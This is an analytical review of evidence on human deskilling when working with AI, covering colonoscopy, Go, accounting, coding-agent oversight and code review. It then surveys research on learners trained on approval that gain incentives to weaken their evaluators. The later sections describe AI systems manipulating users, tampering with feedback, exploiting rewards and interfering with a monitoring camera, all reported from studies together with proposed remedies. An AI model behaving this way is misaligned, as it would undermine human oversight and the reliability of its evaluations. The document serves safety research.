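In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined, and six had performed more. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation that the polyp is an adenoma.

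| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed reliably between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of up to about five percentage points. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

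The improvement that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept is mostly a composition effect. Three of the seven had below-average rates from the start and did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so they lowered the overall rate less. If each doctor counts equally, the average is 32% in the first phase and 30% in the last. All seven were also still gaining experience over the two years or so that they took part, which could have hidden some deskilling.

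Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to study design. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any dependence had time to wear off. This explanation fits a temporary lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their detection rate while they had it. The trial's measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which might be the first ones experienced doctors start to miss.

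The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Okumura and colleagues (2025) installed the software in half of one hospital's examination rooms and collected data from 2021 to 2023 for *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The examinations involved 53 endoscopists, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

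The researchers tracked detection over time with a running total that moves one way when an examination finds an adenoma and the other way when it doesn't, so a change in slope indicates a change in performance. In examinations without AI, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change.

This result is reassuring, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues looked for a trend over the three years after the software arrived, so they could have missed a small drop in the first few weeks. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons during those three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

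An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the findings but notes that the team included developers of the software and that the study covered one hospital. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experts.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and 16 in those with it. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese team argues in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed, since cancers averaging about 2 cm across would be hard to overlook. This explanation seems more likely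 than a distraction strong enough to hide half the cancers. But if the matching failed for cancer, it may have failed for adenomas too, which weakens the study's comparisons.

Learning with AI from the start may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. Although the study covered 6,000 examinations, it included only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned, and one unusually good trainee could account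 for much of the difference.

A much larger American study had the comparison clinics that the Polish one lacked. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), 42 randomly chosen veterans' hospitals and clinics received the software and 97 others did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. Deskilling can't easily explain this gap, because the comparison doctors had not been given AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that it might explain the gap in earlier trials. The study combined all examinations at the facilities with AI, whether or not the doctor used it, so it does not show how well those doctors would do alone, and Dominitz and colleagues describe deskilling as undetermined.

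AI can also become less helpful for reasons unrelated to how well doctors perform without it. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* examined 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. If tired doctors had become used to the alerts and begun to ignore them, as the title suggests, a night's sleep might restore the benefit. A clinic that compared only its doctors' monthly averages would not see this decline within the day.

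GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists from the American study. Nearly 78% liked using the software, and a quarter worried about over-reliance. Such surveys record concern, which is an unreliable measure of skill because doctors can worry without having lost any ability, or lose it without noticing.

### Go players and accountants

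Professional Go players have had superhuman programs to learn from since the mid-2010s. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

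Professionals normally play their matches without a program's help, so this is an improvement in unaided skill. Its timing suggests that the programs caused it, although there was no comparison group without access to them. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' usual openings, which a similar program would grade highly. But those openings are good, so a player who remembers them does play better.

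Unlike most people who work with AI, Go players choose their own moves before they see the program's, as did the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero. The program therefore adds to their practice without replacing it. They also have a strong reason to keep learning, since they must play their opponents without its help.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, a case study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), describes a company that had used software for years to handle its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and equipment as they age. When the company stopped using the software, its accountants had to do the work themselves, and only then found that they no longer had all the knowledge they needed.

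This case is closer to Bainbridge's account of plant operators than the colonoscopy studies are, because the software had taken over a whole task. But the evidence is what people at one company told researchers, without tests of their skill before or after, so it can't show how much each person had forgotten or how much they had never learned because the software was already doing the work. It does suggest that organisations might underestimate deskilling because nobody has to find out what the staff can still do while the software works.

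### How users of coding agents change their habits

People who use coding agents can choose how closely to supervise them, and their choices leave a record. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless users changed the setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by The Greek Courier, describes how people gradually allowed it to do more on its own. Blockchain News gives these figures from the research:

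| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

The first row could mean that people became complacent and stopped checking after hundreds of sessions in which nothing went badly wrong. The second row suggests that people monitor selectively, watching for signs of trouble instead of approving routine steps. An experienced programmer who does this might supervise better than a beginner who reads every request.

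The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for selective monitoring than it seems. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt to stop it, so part of the rise may be the same objections in a different form. Turns may also be longer when the agent doesn't stop to ask. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, and watches just as closely through a turn twice as long, the chance rises to almost 10%. The Decoder also plays down the change, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

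The first row also has possible explanations other than complacency. The Anthropic report notes that some people may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who didn't trust the agent may also have given up on it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the experienced users a more trusting group even if nobody's trust changed. And because the models improved, checking them less may have become reasonable.

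Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, offers better evidence that some checking is a formality. The company says that users approve 97% of permission requests and that manual review can become habitual. It also reports that a mode with fewer interruptions did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it more, so an outside test would be more convincing.

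We can't tell from the 97% figure alone whether users are careful. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who refuses those 30 approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 at random, but that user would stop only about one of the harmful requests. To tell whether users are complacent or monitoring selectively, Anthropic would need to know how often they stop harmful actions, how often they stop harmless ones, and whether these rates change as the same people gain experience.

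### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers at most software companies check one another's work before it becomes part of the product. The author submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague can comment on it, approve it or ask for improvements. When AI helps authors write faster, their colleagues have more to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Their output, measured in completed changes per developer, doubled in ten months. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. The researchers estimate that developers' own adoption and use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once and may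 or may not be due to AI.

Over the same period, the total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
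| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. That looks more like the same amount of attention spread over more work than a loss of interest in checking. Reviewers also don't seem to have trusted AI's code more than people's. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and were about as likely to get a human review. However, the company's labels may be inaccurate, and AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the comparison didn't capture.

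Review has also thinned at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Some of this decline could be due to longer changes. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which would reduce comments per line by 43% even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change.

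Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly at the company in He and colleagues' study. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, but very little evidence of whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

The number of reversals depends on both how many flawed changes people propose and how many of those the reviewers miss. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed changes have a serious flaw and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. If better AI then halves the number of flawed changes to 50, but overloaded reviewers catch only 30, 20 still get through. The share of changes that the company later reverses could stay the same even though the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. The new AI reviewers could also hide such a decline by catching mistakes that people now miss.

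Someone also has to notice a flaw before the company can reverse the change that caused it. A security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years, and people who have read less of the code are probably slower to find such problems. Even when they find one, they often repair it with a new change instead of removing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times at this company, compared with 1.8 times for all changes on the same estimate. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones, but they found no sign that developers fixed bugs unusually often soon after completing an AI-written change.

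The company could estimate its reviewers' accuracy more directly by having experienced engineers re-examine at length a random sample of each year's approved changes. The engineers would count the serious flaws the first reviewers had let through. They would also re-examine a similar sample of rejected changes and count the sound ones the reviewers had wrongly rejected.

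## Removing the learner's incentive to weaken its supervisor

A learner trained on the approvals of those overloaded code reviewers would have scored higher as they caught fewer flaws. Suppose 30% of a learner's work is flawed and its evaluator always approves sound work. An evaluator who catches 80% of the flaws approves 76% of the work, and one who catches 50% approves 85%. The learner's approval rate is nine points higher with the less careful evaluator, though its work is no better. To gain those nine points with the more careful evaluator, the learner would have to reduce the flawed portion of its work from 30% to just under 19%.

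The influence incentive is the reward a learner can gain by changing its evaluator instead of its work. If f is the share of the work that is flawed and h is the share of flaws the evaluator catches, the approval rate is 1 − f × h. The gain from a weaker evaluator therefore shrinks as the work improves. When 10% of the work is flawed, lowering h from 80% to 50% raises approval by three percentage points. But a weaker evaluator also rewards improvement less. Cutting f by ten percentage points raises approval by eight points when h is 80%, and by five when h is 50%.

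A system can learn to weaken its supervisor without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when reward follows it. If training credits an output with approvals that come later in the session, it also reinforces anything in that output that made the evaluator less careful. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about tired supervisors, arguing that the problem can arise just because developers reward approval when they want well-checked work.

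A learner may exploit some evaluators even if most are careful. In simulated conversations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that a model trained on user feedback learned to behave harmfully only towards users who would reward it for this, even when those users made up 2% of the population. That model exploited existing weaknesses, but the theory below also covers a learner that creates them.

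### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that acts while still learning its goal. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer a parent gives as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. Whether the child can rig the result depends on what the parents would say.

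| The parents' answers | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals the same answer either way | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

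A learning process is riggable if the reward function that the learner can expect to end up with, on average, depends on how it acts. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds w of P(R | w) × P(w | history),

where R is a reward function and the history is everything the learner has done and observed.

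Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in expectation if the set of possible worlds is large enough. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling of its rewards, the learner's best policy gives up reward by every standard it might learn. For example, if the child loses a point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in, the child's best policy is still to ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

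A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version of the example, both parents would have said "doctor". The program never asked them, so it kept counting each career at half its value and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's standard, under which it could have scored 0.9.

Keeping the odds fixed is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and before the toss the program can arrange to be rewarded when its own side loses. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable, but the program can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, an evaluator could become more lenient about the learner's most common flaws and stricter about rare ones while their average strictness stayed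 the same.

Training on approval is riggable whenever the learner's outputs change what its evaluators can be expected to approve. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem because supervision is meant to let people correct the learner as they go. They propose basing the reward on a judgment the learner can't affect. For example, a learner told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the learner on, it gains nothing by doing so. Developers can't observe what an evaluator would have thought without the learner, but they could approximate it by asking people who have never worked with it.

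### Hidden incentives

Crediting each output only with its own score may not remove a learner's incentive to weaken its supervisor. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the incentive can return, using learners that change the data they later receive, such as a recommender that improves its predictions by making its users more predictable. There is an incentive for a behaviour if it would improve performance. The paper calls the incentive hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

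In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gave it half a point immediately, and cooperating gave it a full point on the next turn. The researchers rewarded it only for the current turn, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added an outer loop, which trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to cooperate, although the reward and each program's own training had not changed.

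A company could add such a loop without noticing. If it trains each model on single answers but keeps the versions whose approval ratings rise most over three months, it selects both for models that do better work and for models that make their evaluators less careful.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments, so that if a learner invested in one environment, the next learner there got the benefit. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had made users' interests drift faster and further. The equivalent for human evaluators would be to swap model versions between groups of them. The recommender result is a reason to test this before relying on it.

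### Eight objectives for people who change

Armstrong's remedy treats the evaluator's uninfluenced judgment as the right one, but people can change for the better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide whose judgment should count when an AI can change the person judging it.

| What the AI maximises | Main problem |
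|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the person as they then are | Changing the person can pay off later |
| Approval of everything by the person as they end up | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Approval by the person as they started | Early mistakes become permanent |
| Approval by the person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI gets no credit for improving their judgment further |
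| Approval at each moment, with no influence on the person allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Approval of the next step only | Some influence pays off at once |
| Approval by one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Results that every version of the person prefers to inaction, with ties broken efficiently | May permit only inaction |

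In the example for the first row, Bob can become a conspiracy theorist. He rates the AI's first exposure of him to conspiracies at −100 and each later exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the approval he gives at the time of each exposure, its total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

These deliberately small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will avoid the problem. They hope for trade-offs that people find acceptable, like those people make when they help one another.

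Deciding which version of an evaluator was right is easier for competence than for preferences. If an evaluator stops noticing a bug that crashes the program, we know the earlier version was right because the program still crashes. The seventh objective is therefore much less arbitrary when the answer can be checked independently. The problem remains for judgments of tone, usefulness or acceptable risk.

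### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, try to break the link between an action and its effect on the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws two actions independently from its current policy (its probabilities of acting in each possible way).
2. It carries out the first action. The second is only a query.
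3. The evaluator scores the query, possibly after the first action has affected them.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to its score. The action carried out gets no credit.

In a made-up example, an assistant can write plain reports, which deserve a score of 6, or confident ones, which deserve 5. Reading a confident report puts the evaluator in a trusting mood and adds 3 to the next score they give.

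| Report the evaluator has just read | Score if asked about a plain report | Score if asked about a confident report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 |
| Confident | 9 | 8 |

In standard training, the evaluator scores only the report they have just read, so training compares the 6 with the 8 and favours confident reports. Decoupled training uses all four cells, and the plain report scores one point higher than the confident one in both rows.

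The proof assumes that any influence shifts the scores of all queries equally, so it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which specifically raise their own scores. Suppose confident reports add 3 points only to the scores of other confident reports. If a share p of the reports people read are confident, a queried confident report averages 5 + 3p points and a plain one 6, so training favours confidence once p exceeds a third. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still works when such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work. They also assume that the evaluator's approval is accurate to begin with and accounts for an action's long-term consequences.

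The tests used a simulated 3D world in which a program collected apples. Its feedback passed through movable blocks, so the program could change the feedback by disturbing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
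| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |

Limiting approval to one step ahead produced most of the improvement, and decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The tampering that was left, in 6% of episodes, was probably accidental, because a program trained on the true reward tampered just as often despite having nothing to gain from it.

A network trained on the true reward, rather than a person, supplied the approval for roughly 100 million steps. At three seconds per judgment, one person would need more than nine years without a break, so a real system would have to learn from far fewer judgments. People may also find the queries harder, since they have to imagine what an action would have led to. If the action is never taken, the evaluator can't learn from its outcome.

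The method is also poorly suited to slow changes in the evaluator. In the opening example, the evaluator's decline raises approval of flawed work from 20% to 50% and leaves approval of sound work at 100%. Decoupled training would still favour sound work, but by 50 percentage points instead of 80, and by nothing for any kind of flaw that the evaluator no longer notices. Habit could cause a worse problem, because the queries and the actions come from the same policy. Months of reading fluent answers might make an evaluator more generous to the sort of answer the learner will ask about. Decoupled approval treats the evaluator's current judgment as correct, so developers would have to find the change some other way, for example by having old outputs rated again.

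### Separating the choice of queries from the reward

A learner rewarded for approval can increase its reward by steering people towards its better work, so a separate process should choose what they judge. One candidate is the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues, which scores a question by how much the answer would reveal, regardless of whether it is favourable. The rule's tests with people were too short to show whether this separation protects evaluators over months.

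A rule for choosing which questions to ask people is safest when it considers one question at a time. If developers score a question-choosing program over months on how well it predicts people's answers, it can raise its score by making those people more predictable, the incentive Krueger and colleagues describe. Predictable evaluators are not necessarily better ones, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when they trained people to judge by partial return.

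The separation also has to cover what people see before a question. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants watched a video of either safe or unsafe driving, then compared 15 pairs of clips that all showed legal driving. The video significantly changed their preferences, apparently by changing what they believed the driving agent could do. A learner that writes the introduction or summary above each case could therefore influence the answer even if it didn't choose the cases.

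Choosing questions at random gives the learner the least influence, but it requires more answers and doesn't match cases to the evaluator's weaknesses. A developer could restore some of the lost teaching value by adding a second program that chooses practice cases. Its reward would depend on how accurately evaluators later answer questions with known answers without help, and not on the approval the learner receives.

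### Scoring by people the learner has not influenced

If newcomers who still catch 80% of flaws do the scoring, the learner in the opening example gets 76% no matter how careless its regular evaluators become. For this to work, the regular evaluators' approvals must not be used in any part of training, including decisions about which version to keep.

Adding more evaluators does not alone remove the learner's incentive to weaken its supervisor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a systematic shift in raters' preferences can remain after averaging and enter the learned reward. The paper focuses on raters under prolonged psychological strain, but the argument applies to any shift that raters share.

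Developers also cannot rely on evaluators to notice that their judgments have changed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. In a separate test on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, and the usual accuracy measure hardly changed. AI judges are not an easy substitute, since nearly all of the 15 Wu tested yielded to explicit social pressure.

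Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, planting errors, auditing past decisions and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval. They would train on approval only if developers check it against independent measures of how well people are supervising. These proposals are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues argue for them without testing them. They also warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to judge performance.

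A developer could also correct the score instead of replacing the evaluator, by dividing the disapproval rate by the share of planted flaws the evaluator catches. If 30% of the work is flawed and the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the disapproval rate falls from 24% to 15%. The corrected rate stays at 30% (24% / 0.8 before the decline and 15% / 0.5 after it), so the learner gains nothing from the decline. But if the evaluator still catches 80% of planted flaws while catching only 50% of real ones, the corrected rate falls to 19% (15% / 0.8), and the learner again benefits from weakening the evaluator.

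Letting only newcomers score the learner's work wastes experience. If practice explains why the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind improved, this rule would give up that improvement. The learner would also get no reward for making its regular evaluators better. Experienced people could still check work before release, provided their verdicts don't affect the learner's reward.

For some tasks, the reward can depend on later events instead of an evaluator's opinion. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to make predictions and rewards it according to what happened afterwards, which the model could not have known when it made them, though an AI may still help decide whether an event occurred. This method works only for questions whose answers will become known, and it is safest when nobody acts on the predictions, because a model whose forecasts move a market could help make them true.

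### Limits on how far ahead the learner is rewarded

The remaining option is to shorten the period over which an action can earn credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with an overseer who looks further ahead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA uses

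reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

The MONA paper proves that a learner trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control current ones, including the overseer's approval. MONA would therefore remove the reward for making an evaluator careless next month, but not the reward for a persuasive answer today. Wen and colleagues' disputed result concerned persuasive answers of this kind.

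In one of the team's experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate, more thorough set. The model was influencing the standard used to judge its work, much as a learner might influence an evaluator. However, another language model rated the tests, and no people took part.

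The overseer has to judge a plan by whether it seems good, not by how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, multi-step strategies for exploiting the reward came back. This limits how far real outcomes can compensate for unreliable evaluators, at least where the learner can affect those outcomes.

It also makes the method depend on the overseer's foresight. In one grid world, a program could interfere with the camera that monitored it. With a less accurate overseer, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but looking too far ahead led it to interfere with the camera. An overseer who loses skill could therefore leave developers with a narrower range of planning horizons at which the learner does the task well without cheating.

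Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in that grid world with one learned from examples.

| Training | Exploited the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a program that rarely manages the task has had little chance to exploit it. The 11.9% may be low because Heath trained that program for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

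Short horizons can also encourage the wrong kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but erodes readers' trust in the website later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead ignores that later loss. They also point out that a learner can't discover any influence that takes more steps than its horizon allows, which rules out long-term teaching as well as long-term manipulation. In the formal model, for example, an algorithm rewarded one patient at a time would never show the doctor the misread test.

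MONA partly avoids this problem, because an overseer who expects a lesson to help can reward it immediately. The learner is then rewarded for lessons that look useful. Someone has to test the evaluator later, without the learner's help, to find out whether the lessons are useful, and under MONA's rule that result can't go back into the learner's reward. Developers could use the result to correct the overseer's forecasts, but if they use it to choose between versions of the learner, they add an outer loop like the one in Krueger's tests.
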